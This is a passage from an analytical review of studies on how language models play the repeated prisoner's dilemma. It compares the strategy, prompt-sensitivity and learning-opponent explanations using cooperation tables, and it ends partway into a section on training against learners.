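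Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics instead, a standard equation for very large populations. They first measured the average payoff of every type of player against every other. If x is a type's share of the population, its growth rate is

x × (the type's average payoff − the average payoff of the whole population).

No further matches are necessary, because the payoffs between types stay fixed and only the shares change. For example, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each in a ten-round game, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14. If x is the share of tit-for-tat, it grows when

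30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x), which simplifies to x > 1/17.

Above a share of about 6%, tit-for-tat takes over the population, and below it the defectors do.

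## The view that models have strategies of their own

Researchers have offered three explanations for why language models cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and these lead to different predictions. If a model has a strategy of its own, it should respond to defection by the same rule against every opponent, and it should keep that rule when the prompt is reworded but the game stays the same. It should also defect in a known last round if it aims to maximize its points. If the prompt sets the behaviour, the response to defection should shift with the wording, last-round defection should depend on what the prompt emphasizes, and different models should respond alike to the same prompt. If reciprocity comes from training against opponents that adapt, a model should punish a defection and then resume cooperation, since this teaches a learning opponent to cooperate. It should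 also keep cooperating in a known last round unless its training games had one, and models trained in other ways should lack the pattern. These predictions are rough, and not every researcher discussed below argues for one of the three explanations.

### Distinct profiles in seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue most directly that models have strategies, concluding that language models are a new form of strategic actor. In their seven evolutionary tournaments, the models made 31,949 moves and gave a short written reason for each. Four tournaments tested two generations of OpenAI and Google models, each with a 10% and a 25% chance that a game would end after each round. A fifth kept returning a random player to the population, and a sixth made games very short. The seventh started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the random player and a Bayesian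 learner.

The Bayesian learner, which played in all seven tournaments, assigns probabilities to four strategies its opponent might be using: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect. It updates the probabilities after every move and plays the best response to the most likely one.

The models nearly always survived, but so did many other entrants. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, none of the 12 strategies gained or lost a copy in five phases. In the 10% tournament, the Bayesian learner, which had only four hypotheses, did better than either language model. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked sixth and seventh by points per move.

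The better evidence for strategies is how each model responded to the previous round. The table gives the percentage of moves that were C after each outcome.

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% stopping chance | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% stopping chance | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, returning random player | 99.3 | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
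| GPT-4o mini, three-model tournament | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% stopping chance | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% stopping chance | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, returning random player | 99.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three-model tournament | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three-model tournament | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

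All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, but they differed after either player defected. GPT-4o mini cooperated more often than Gemini after CD, DC and DD in all four tournaments, and after CD and DC its lowest rate was above Gemini's highest. Claude was the most forgiving of the three, though it played in only one tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles strategic fingerprints. If each model had its own strategy, we would expect consistent differences between models facing the same conditions.

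The percentages are less stable than their ordering. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of CD outcomes in the first tournament listed and after 47.3% in the three-model one, although the stopping chance was 10% in both. A change of opponents couldn't triple this percentage if the model's rule depended only on the previous round, but it could if the rule took more of the history into account, because a first defection after ten cooperative rounds is a different situation from the fifth defection in a row. The percentages average over all these histories, so Pal and colleagues don't treat them as strategies.

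Payne and Alloui-Cros also see adaptation in Gemini's overall cooperation rate, which was 85.2% in the first 10% tournament and 92.5% in the three-model tournament. They think Gemini worked out that it was no longer facing simple automatons and that cooperation would benefit it. But in both tournaments, Gemini cooperated after 99.2% of rounds in which both players cooperated, so its overall rate would have risen without any new insight if more of its partners had kept mutual cooperation going.

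Their comparison of older and newer models has a similar weakness. Against win-stay, lose-shift, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 29.3 points a match and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7. They attribute the increase to more systematic cooperation, but it is less than a player earns in three rounds of mutual cooperation. Match lengths were random, so the newer model may have scored higher partly because it played longer matches. Against grim trigger, the newer model scored lower, with 21.9 points against 24.6.

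### Five models and five situations

Pal and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed histories by describing only one earlier round. The table gives the memory-1 vectors from their baseline prompt, based on 50 answers in each of the five situations. The last column, calculated from the vectors, gives the points per round that an opponent would earn by always defecting when the stopping probability w is 0.01.

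| Model | Round one; CC, CD, DC, DD | Nearest known strategy | Constant defector earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1; 1, 0, 1, 1 | Forgiver | 3.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82; 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o | 1; 1, 0, 0, 0 | Grim trigger | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | 1; 1, 0, 0.54, 1 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1; 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat | 2.74 |

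In the endless game, all five vectors are partner strategies, including Gemini's, whose copies eventually settle into full cooperation. Pal and colleagues point out that partners are a vanishingly small fraction of all memory-1 strategies, so a model that picked its five numbers at random would almost never produce one.

The result is less surprising for a model that nearly always gives the same answer in the same situation. Only 32 memory-1 rules have cooperation probabilities that are all 0 or 1, and six of them are partners in the endless game with these payoffs. All six cooperate after CC, defect after CD, and either open with C or cooperate after DD. A model that did just these things would be a partner whether or not it had any concept of equilibrium.

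At w = 0.01, only GPT-4o and Llama still have Nash equilibrium strategies. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, is never an equilibrium once the game can end, because a constant defector earns slightly more against it than a cooperator does. GPT-5's strategy fails for the same reason. Gemini's strategy fails because a player facing it would do better by switching to Claude's, which recovers more smoothly and earns 2.98 points against it. Two copies of Gemini's strategy average 2.96 points, because each opens with D in 18% of cases and they sometimes lose points before they settle into cooperation.

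These failures are small. Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-1 opponents and counted those that earned more against each model than a copy of that model did. These made up 2.01% of the opponents for Claude, 0.82% for GPT-5 and under 0.01% for Gemini.

A control experiment gives the strategy view some of its best support. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected all 50 times when the prompt described a single game with no further interaction, but always opened with cooperation when it mentioned several rounds. A general tendency to be kind or to pick the first option listed would have produced cooperation in both cases. Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50 in the single game. Llama cooperated all 50 times, so its opening cooperation in the repeated game doesn't show that it took later rounds into account.

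### What changes with a second remembered round

If the vectors describe strategies that the models hold, the models should still follow those strategies when given a slightly longer record of play. Pal and colleagues tested this with prompts that described the last two rounds, again asking 50 times in each situation. They also wanted to see how models would do with longer memory because there is comparatively little research on strategies that use it.

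GPT-4o played much as it had when it saw one round, cooperating after most histories that ended in CC and defecting after nearly all others. GPT-5's choices also depended on the earlier round, so a rule based on one round can't describe them. It almost always defected after CD unless it had exploited the other player in the round before, in which case it cooperated 46 times out of 50. This means it usually accepted one round of retaliation for its own defection.

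Claude played Forgiver when it saw one previous round but not when it saw two. With one round in view, it cooperated after DC all 50 times. With two in view, it cooperated after DC only if the round before had been CD, and it defected every time after the other three histories. A single rule could explain the answers after DC if Claude, seeing only its own defection, assumes it was retaliation, but the same assumption wrongly predicts defection after DD, where Claude cooperated all 50 times.

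The two versions of Claude's rule also play differently. Against constant defection they give these first seven moves:

- One round remembered: C D C D C D C
- Two rounds remembered: C D D C D D C

The extra information made Claude's play safer. A constant defector averages about 3 points a round against the first version and 2.33 against the second, so the second is harder to exploit. It also still cooperates in a very long game.

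Llama moved the other way. After CD it cooperated 13 times out of 50 when the prompt showed only the previous round, 3 times when the prompt called that round the first of the game, and 38 times when the prompt showed mutual cooperation before it. With two rounds in view, it reliably defected only after being exploited twice in a row. A constant defector would face a repeating cycle of two cooperative moves and one defection and average 3.67 points, so Llama's longer-memory strategy is not a Nash equilibrium. Gemini's isn't one either. If one of two copies opens with D, both are likely to defect for good, which happens in almost one game in five.

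Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced partner strategies with two remembered rounds, but only GPT-4o's was close to the rule it had used before. For the others, a name such as Forgiver or generous tit-for-tat describes answers to one kind of prompt and may be a poor guide to how the model would play a full match.

### Tournaments without live players

Pal and colleagues also compared the models in tournaments, whose results they calculated from the vectors without having the models play each other. They took the vectors two at a time and worked out what each would earn. After any outcome, the two vectors give the chances of all four possible next outcomes. For example, if both players cooperate after CC with probability 1, mutual cooperation lasts until the game ends. If one of them instead does so with probability 0.9, the chance of another CC is 0.9. They applied this from the first round onwards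 and weighted each round by the chance that the game gets that far, which gave the exact average payoff.

Claude averages 2.98 points a round against Gemini, slightly below the 3 points it would get from full cooperation, because Gemini sometimes defects in the first round. Both models cooperate throughout in 82% of games. In the other 18%, Gemini opens by defecting, Claude retaliates, and the two need a few rounds to return to cooperation. Claude loses about 12 points in each of these games, which averages to roughly two points per 100 rounds across all games.

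The other four models cooperate fully with each other, so the ranking in the baseline tournament depends mainly on how well each one handles Gemini's occasional opening defection. GPT-5 came first with a total of 14.9793 over five pairings, and Claude came second with 14.9792. With such small differences and so few players, most of them cooperative, adding a few habitual defectors could change the order.

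Pal and colleagues ran such calculations for 15 versions of the experiment: the baseline, a prompt that adds "Play like a pro", four stated stopping probabilities and nine sets of payoffs. According to their main text, Claude won 12 of the 15 and never placed below third. They take this as a sign of Forgiver's robust success.

Their supplementary tables don't support this. Claude comes first in seven of the 15, including two ties, and fourth or fifth in four. GPT-4o has no wins in the main text's count but three outright wins in the tables. One of Claude's seven wins came with the "pro" prompt, where its answers were close to win-stay, lose-shift, so that win doesn't count for Forgiver.

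The nine payoff versions show where Forgiver goes wrong. They pay 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator and x for mutual defection, with x running from 1 to 9. Forgiver cooperates in every other round against a constant defector, who then averages

((10 + x) + x)/2 = 5 + x.

This exceeds the 10 points from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. Yet Claude gave the same answers as Forgiver at all values of x from 1 to 9. In the supplementary tables, it ranks first at 1, 2, 3 and 5, and no better than third at 6 and above. An unchanging pattern can therefore be a sign that a model is not responding to the incentives, although one also looks for stability in a strategy.

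### The tournament against 240 classical strategies

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft report that language models matched or outperformed the best of 240 classical strategies. They describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, the qualities that Axelrod and later researchers found in successful programs. If the result holds, it extends the evidence to far more opponents than any other live tournament discussed here.

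The paper's account is hard to weigh because it doesn't name the models, and its table of behavioural scores covers 13 classical strategies but no language model. The ranking by wins also fits poorly with the description of the models as generous. A player can only get ahead in points by defecting while the other cooperates, so the winner of a match is always the player who defected more often. A surplus of wins therefore means that the models defected more than many of their opponents did, which can happen when a grim player keeps punishing an opponent that has gone back to cooperating.

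Singh and colleagues also switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. In their results table, the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants, but they write in the introduction that models adapted more slowly than people. Even a quick adjustment wouldn't show that a model had detected the switch, because tit-for-tat responds to a new opponent within a round without keeping any record of the old one.

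Another entry in the results table looks wrong. Against a fixed opponent, the model cooperated in 81.4% of its moves and earned 4.25 points. A cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5, so a model with this cooperation rate can average at most 3.37 points a round, if both figures cover the same rounds.

### What the written reasons add

A stable pattern of moves could come from a simple habit, so Payne and Alloui-Cros rely heavily on the reasons the models wrote. They had two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, code a random 10% of these texts for mentions of how long the game might last and for hypotheses about the opponent.

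OpenAI's and Google's models both discussed the opponent in about three-quarters of the reasons they gave. Google's models mentioned the length of the game in about 95% of their reasons, compared with 76% for OpenAI's. The breakdown by tournament implies lower rates, about 70% for Google's models and 58% for OpenAI's.

Some of the models' explanations look like real inference. In one match, Gemini identified that its opponent was alternating between cooperating and defecting, predicted that it would defect next, and defected. Gemini then wrote that defecting would be better whatever the opponent did. That is the argument for defecting in a single-round game, and it would justify defecting against any opponent, so the prediction may not be why Gemini defected.

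The central question is whether the models' stated reasons produce their moves or merely accompany them. Payne and Alloui-Cros believe the reasons produce the moves, and cite correlations between the two. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of cases in which their text modelled the opponent and in none of the cases in which it didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%.

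Part of this link comes from how the texts were coded. The Anthropic coder counted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves as opponent modelling, while the Google coder required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's type. A text that justifies retaliation will nearly always mention the defection that prompted it, so under the Anthropic coder's looser definition, retaliation will almost always appear with opponent modelling, whatever role the text plays in the decision.

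Their argument is stronger because the prompt asked for the reason before the move. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so a written reason can influence the move. But the model may already have been likely to make that move and have written a reason to match. Both accounts predict that reasons and moves will agree, so agreement alone doesn't show which is correct.

Payne and Alloui-Cros find further support in the models' mistakes. In one game against the random player, OpenAI's model cooperated after writing that both sides had cooperated throughout, although the opponent had just defected. They argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had already decided its move from the true record. But a misreading of the record could have caused both the false statement and the move. The newer OpenAI model also cooperated after 18.5% of such defections in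 the 25% tournament, so a single case is weak evidence.

Claude used the same chance of a game ending to justify both defecting and cooperating, which makes the written reasons look rather flexible. Both games were against the random player and had a 10% chance of ending after each round. In one, Claude called this a high probability, said that immediate points mattered more than a long relationship, and defected. In the other, it had just been exploited, but it cited the same 10% and cooperated in the hope of a longer relationship. The games' different histories may account for the different moves.

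Payne and Alloui-Cros did not alter a reason before the model chose its move or ask for the move first, either of which could show whether the text matters. Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, so their results show that conditional cooperation doesn't require a written explanation. GPT-5 could still reason internally before it answered, but GPT-4o has no such hidden step, and it produced one of the clearest conditional patterns in the study.

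### Whether the models could be recalling a familiar game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so a model could have learned from its training text to cooperate first and retaliate against defection. The prompts often make the game easy to recognize. Singh and colleagues named it in theirs, and Payne and Alloui-Cros used the letters C and D with the standard payoffs. In one of the reasons it gave in the latter study, Gemini described tit-for-tat as highly effective in repeated games and, much as Axelrod had, as nice, retaliatory and forgiving. Pal and colleagues removed the names, but their baseline payoffs were still the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

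Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that the models can draw on this literature, but argue that it couldn't have supplied their moves, because the tournaments involved chance, unknown game lengths and opponents that no published tournament had included. But a model can apply a rule from the literature to opponents that don't appear there. Tit-for-tat, written in a few lines of Python, played against the same language models in six of these tournaments and lasted to the final phase in five.

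Their other argument is that the models played differently even though they had presumably been trained on the same literature. This is evidence against all of them retrieving one standard answer, but it doesn't show that they reasoned. Differences in training could also give two models different habits, or make them more likely to retrieve different parts of that literature.

A model can recall a rule and still have a strategy, just as a person who learned tit-for-tat from a book and plays it consistently has one. The strategy view depends on whether the model applies the rule sensibly when the details change. The payoff experiments by Pal and colleagues help test this because payoffs such as 10, 0, 17 and 7 are much less familiar than Axelrod's.

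As x rose from 1 to 9 and defection became more tempting, GPT-5's cooperation after DD fell from 49 times out of 50 to 24. Gemini opened with cooperation 46 times at the lowest value of x and 5 times at the highest. Neither change was perfectly smooth, but both went in the direction the theory predicts, and simply recalling a named strategy would not produce such gradual shifts. Claude's answers stayed the same throughout, which looks more like a fixed rule, whatever its origin, than a response to the payoffs.

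## The view that models follow the prompt more than the opponent

On this view, much of what looks like reciprocity comes from the prompt's wording and the model's own past moves, rather than from responding to the opponent. Suppose two copies of a model read the same prompt, and the wording inclines both to cooperate. Each will then cooperate after the other's cooperation, as two tit-for-tat players would. If the wording inclines them to defect, each will defect after the other's defection. The record of the game can add to this effect because it lists the model's own earlier moves, and a model that continues what it has been doing will look consistent against any opponent.

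### Separating the opponent's move from the model's own

Let CC, CD, DC and DD stand for a player's chances of cooperating after those outcomes. Two measures then separate the influence of the two players' last moves:

reciprocity = (CC + DC − CD − DD)/2

persistence = (CC + CD − DC − DD)/2

Reciprocity is how much more often a player cooperates after the other player's C than after the other player's D. Persistence is how much more often it cooperates after its own C than after its own D. Subtracting one from the other gives

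persistence − reciprocity = (2CD − 2DC)/2 = CD − DC.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often mistake CD − DC for a measure of reciprocity. A player might cooperate with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.6 after CD, 0.4 after DC and 0.1 after DD. The other player's cooperation raises this player's chance of cooperating by 0.3, whichever move it made itself, so its reciprocity is 0.3. Its own previous cooperation raises that chance by 0.5, which is its persistence. Because its persistence is greater than its reciprocity, it cooperates more often after being exploited (CD) than after exploiting (DC), which looks like rewarding defection.

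The table gives the values for known rules. Its last column gives a third measure, which Han and colleagues call matching. On the same scale, matching is (CC + DD − CD − DC)/2.

| Rule | CC, CD, DC, DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
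| Forgiver | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat own last move | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate or always defect | all 1 or all 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift scores zero on both reciprocity and persistence, as the unconditional rules do, yet it does respond to the opponent. After its own C, it cooperates only if the opponent cooperated, and after its own D, only if the opponent defected, so the two responses cancel out when averaged. Persistence can mislead too. Grim trigger has a persistence of 0.5, but it starts defecting only because the opponent defected, and its own last move then indicates that this has happened.

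### Five models playing their own copies

Han and colleagues had each of five models play ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt described a police interrogation, gave the number of rounds and asked the model to minimize its penalties, which were 0, 2, 6 and 10 in the basic version. Another line read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They also translated the prompt into five languages and multiplied the penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. In total, the models played 10,000 games and made 200,000 moves. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten penalty scales.

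| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | Cooperation by scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 | 37.1–45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 | 43.8–68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 | 68.2–87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 | 39.9–49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 | 27.4–91.0% |

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only slightly in Claude. Qwen cooperated slightly less often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Reciprocity was positive in the other four models, so Han and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignored their partners.

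Averaging also understates how strongly Claude responded to its partner after cooperating. Reciprocity plus matching equals CC − CD, which is about 0.42 for Claude, and reciprocity minus matching equals DC − DD, which is about 0.07. So a partner's defection cut Claude's cooperation by about 42 percentage points when Claude had cooperated, but the partner's move made little difference when Claude had defected.

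Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four textbook rules. With a sixth model included, only about 120 of 24,000 sequences fitted tit-for-tat but none of the other three rules. This count understates how often play was consistent with tit-for-tat, because it excludes games of unbroken cooperation, which fit several of the rules.

The high persistence doesn't show that models were copying their own earlier moves, because the figures pool games with different prompts. Suppose a model ignores all earlier moves and cooperates in 80% of rounds with one persona line and 10% with the other. In the pooled games, a cooperative move probably comes from a player with the first persona, whose next move will probably be cooperative too. The chance of C is then 72% after the player's own C and 23% after its own D, which gives a persistence of 0.49.

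Qwen is close to this example. Its cooperation rates under the two personas differed by about 73 points on average, so the persona line alone could account for most of its persistence. Differences between languages and penalty scales would also add to it. This persistence is better evidence that the prompt sets behaviour than that models continue their own moves. Calculating the measures separately for each prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

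Pal and colleagues' baseline avoids this pooling because only the described round varied. None of their five models cooperated more often after CD than after DC, so by the formula above, persistence didn't exceed reciprocity in any of them. These models were different from Han and colleagues' models and were prompted without a persona line.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the incentives. The continuation probability that grim trigger needs, (T − R)/(T − P), stays the same because the number cancels out. A player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way whether they run from 0 to 0.1 or from 0 to 10,000.

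Yet cooperation changed with the scale in all five models that Han and colleagues tested, most of all in Grok, whose rates ranged from 27.4% to 91.0%. Grok's cooperation rate varied even more in round one, by 76 points, which can't be a reaction to its partner's moves because Grok hadn't seen any yet.

The scale also changed the effect of the persona. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as cooperative players, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more as selfish ones. The interrogation story may be one reason, since a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why the scale matters.

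The number of digits doesn't seem to be the main cause either, at least for Gemini. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 point, while multiplying them by ten changed it by about 10 points.

These results count against the simplest version of the prompt view, in which the wording alone determines play. As the numbers in the prompt grew, GPT and Grok tended to cooperate more, while Qwen cooperated slightly less, so each model's training must matter as well.

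### The same instructions in different formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested prompts that were meant to carry the same content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), they argued that researchers should vary such prompt details before drawing conclusions from simulated players. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, from October, has the same four authors and uses the same game, so the two papers are one body of evidence. The October paper largely supersedes the earlier one for the game results because it gives fuller figures for all four models and adds a comparison between scripted and live opponents.

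Each model played ten-round games against the four scripts and a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers presented the persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In other conditions, they described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms, or changed the format of the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when a model played a copy of itself.

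| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. The format of the record made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, and the description of the game did not make a significant difference for Gemini. In the May paper, the persona effect was 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek. The May and October figures for DeepSeek probably differ because the May figure compares the same two formats as for GPT-5.2, while the October figure is the largest gap between any two formats.

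The 75-point drop overstates how much the format changed GPT-5.2's own rule, because when the model plays a copy of itself, both players get the new prompt and each responds to the other's changed play. Against the four scripts, the same switch from paragraph to bullet list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average.

Tit-for-tat shows how large this effect can be. If a new prompt makes a tit-for-tat player open with D and changes nothing else, its cooperation over ten rounds falls by 10 points each against always cooperate, always defect and random moves, and by 50 points against tit-for-tat, because the two players then take turns defecting. The average drop across these four opponents is 20 points. Against its own copy, which also opens with D, its cooperation falls from 100% to 0% because each player keeps copying the other's D. A large prompt effect between copies can therefore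 be a sign that the players are reciprocating. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but not for DeepSeek.

Against always cooperate, a player earns 3 points for each C and 5 for each D, so changing the prompt can raise its score by at most 2 points a round. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph. A different opening move alone can't explain this, because a tit-for-tat player that opened with D would have returned to cooperation in round two.

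With the bullet list, GPT-5.2 earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means it still cooperated in about 73% of rounds, far more than the 23% against its own copy. Since the instructions were the same in both cases, the difference must come mainly from the opponents' moves. So GPT-5.2 responded to its opponents when it had the bullet list, but the format affected how readily it cooperated.

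### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding nine different sentences, one at a time, to their baseline prompt. They again asked for 50 answers in each of the five situations. The table shows the chances of cooperation for three of these sentences, first for round one and then for CC, CD, DC and DD.

| Model | "Maximize your own number of points." | "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | "Be a saint." |
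| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0; 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0; 0.24, 0, 0, 0 | 1; 1, 0.04, 1, 1 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0; 0.30, 0, 0, 0 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1; 1, 0, 0.32, 0.76 | 1; 1, 0.60, 1, 1 | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1; 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1; 1, 0.08, 1, 1 | 1; 1, 0, 0.98, 1 |

The first added sentence best supports the prompt view because it adds so little. The baseline prompt already says that the final reward is the total number of points over all rounds, and a separate instruction tells the model to follow specified goals. Yet adding the sentence changed Claude's strategy from Forgiver to always defect, so two copies of Claude playing each other would earn 1 point a round instead of 3. Gemini and GPT-4o also defected in the first round every time, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first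 round and kept cooperating.

Prompts removed cooperation more easily than retaliation. With "Think about fair outcomes", Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always cooperated after mutual cooperation (CC), but at most 3 times out of 50 after they had cooperated and the partner had defected (CD). Only Gemini became forgiving, cooperating 48 times after CD. Llama defected all 50 times after CD even when the prompt asked it to be a saint. In these cases the model still distinguished a partner who had cooperated from one who had defected, despite wording that encouraged kindness.

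### Partners that stay and partners that change

A reciprocal player has less reason to cooperate if its partner changes every round, because the next partner can't repay it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests five small open-weight models over 100 rounds, with either a fixed partner or changing partners. In the human experiment used as a benchmark, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners.

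The models didn't show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both. Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Phi-mini rose from 28% to 50%. Reciprocity can't explain the high rates with changing partners, since the models had no record of those partners' moves. It also isn't needed to explain Qwen's identical rate with a fixed partner.

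Still, several features of the experiment discouraged reciprocity or could have produced cooperation that looked like kindness. The fixed-partner prompt described the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow". It also listed the cooperative option first, which may have raised cooperation rates. Phi's 50% might be little more than random choice. A single agent without memory simulated the changing partner, and the comparison includes no significance tests. The results also do not extend to larger models, since Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected in Pal and colleagues' single-game control.

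### When a strategy should change with the prompt

Defenders of the strategy view can reply that a strategy serves a goal, so it should change when the goal does. When Pal and colleagues told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected after every outcome, which was a reasonable way to follow the instruction. A model told to "be a saint" should likewise play differently. By the same reasoning, a good strategy should respond to new facts about the game, such as a change of partner or a higher chance of stopping. The small open-weight models did badly because most of them didn't respond appropriately to such changes.

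An experiment with a different game helps separate the effect of a new goal from the effect of new wording. In Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys whatever the players have kept, with a probability stated in the prompt. When that probability is zero, contributing only reduces a player's payoff, but four of the five models still contributed.

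Replacing moral phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones didn't reduce these contributions, but most models contributed less when the prompt added that the player was in a paid experiment and that only its own payoff mattered. The original prompt didn't state the player's goal, so some models may have been trying to meet the group's target. The result supports the reply, because the models reacted to a stated goal and not to a change of tone. But Huynh and colleagues also found that the models adapted poorly to their partners. No model settled on contributing nothing when its scripted partners made every contribution a loss.

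The reply doesn't cover a change from a paragraph to a table, or from units to tenths, if the content is otherwise the same, because neither change gives the player a new goal or a new reason to defect. The reply also can't explain why a model should cooperate more when the prompt describes it as selfish. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is a borderline case. The word "own" may suggest a more competitive goal, and always defecting is also an equilibrium, but the payoffs and the stated reward didn't change.

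A second reply is that people are sensitive to framing too. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people reversed their choices between logically equivalent descriptions of a problem, and others in which larger stakes changed how much people cooperated. Such results aren't taken to show that people have no strategies, so sensitivity to wording can't rule out strategies in models either. It does limit how far a result from one prompt applies, especially when the effect is large. Han and colleagues describe human responses to stakes as usually modest and mostly in the same direction within a game, but the models they tested moved in opposite directions, by up to 64 points, when only the units changed.

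Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods, including studies of people, are sensitive to design choices, but they argue that other fields have developed checks for this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable choices. For a claim such as "Claude plays Forgiver", the equivalent check would be to repeat the test with several formats and payoff scales while keeping the stated goal the same.

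## The view that reciprocity comes from training against opponents that learn

On this view, a player comes to reciprocate because the opponents it trained against were learning too, and reciprocating taught them to cooperate. The evidence comes from studies in which researchers trained their own players, some of them language models. It shows what such training can produce, but not how GPT-4o or Claude came to reciprocate, because none of the studies examines how companies trained those models.

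### What a move teaches

A scripted opponent can react to a move, but its rule never changes. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to a defection the same way in the thousandth game as in the first. A learning opponent adjusts its policy (its chances of picking each move in each situation) after a game or a batch of games, towards whatever earned more points, so a move in one game can affect how it plays in every later game. The Bayesian learner in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments is a milder case, since it only revises its beliefs about its opponent. An opponent that has finished training no longer changes between games, much like a script.

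Suppose a simple learner cooperates with the same probability c in every round and, after each long game, moves c in whichever direction raises its score. The table shows what it would learn against each of four rules in an endless game with the usual payoffs. The extortionate rule, from Press and Dyson, earns a surplus over the mutual-defection payoff that is three times the opponent's.

| Rule the learner faces | Learner's points if it never cooperates | Learner's points if it always cooperates | Rule's own points once the learner has adjusted |
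| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

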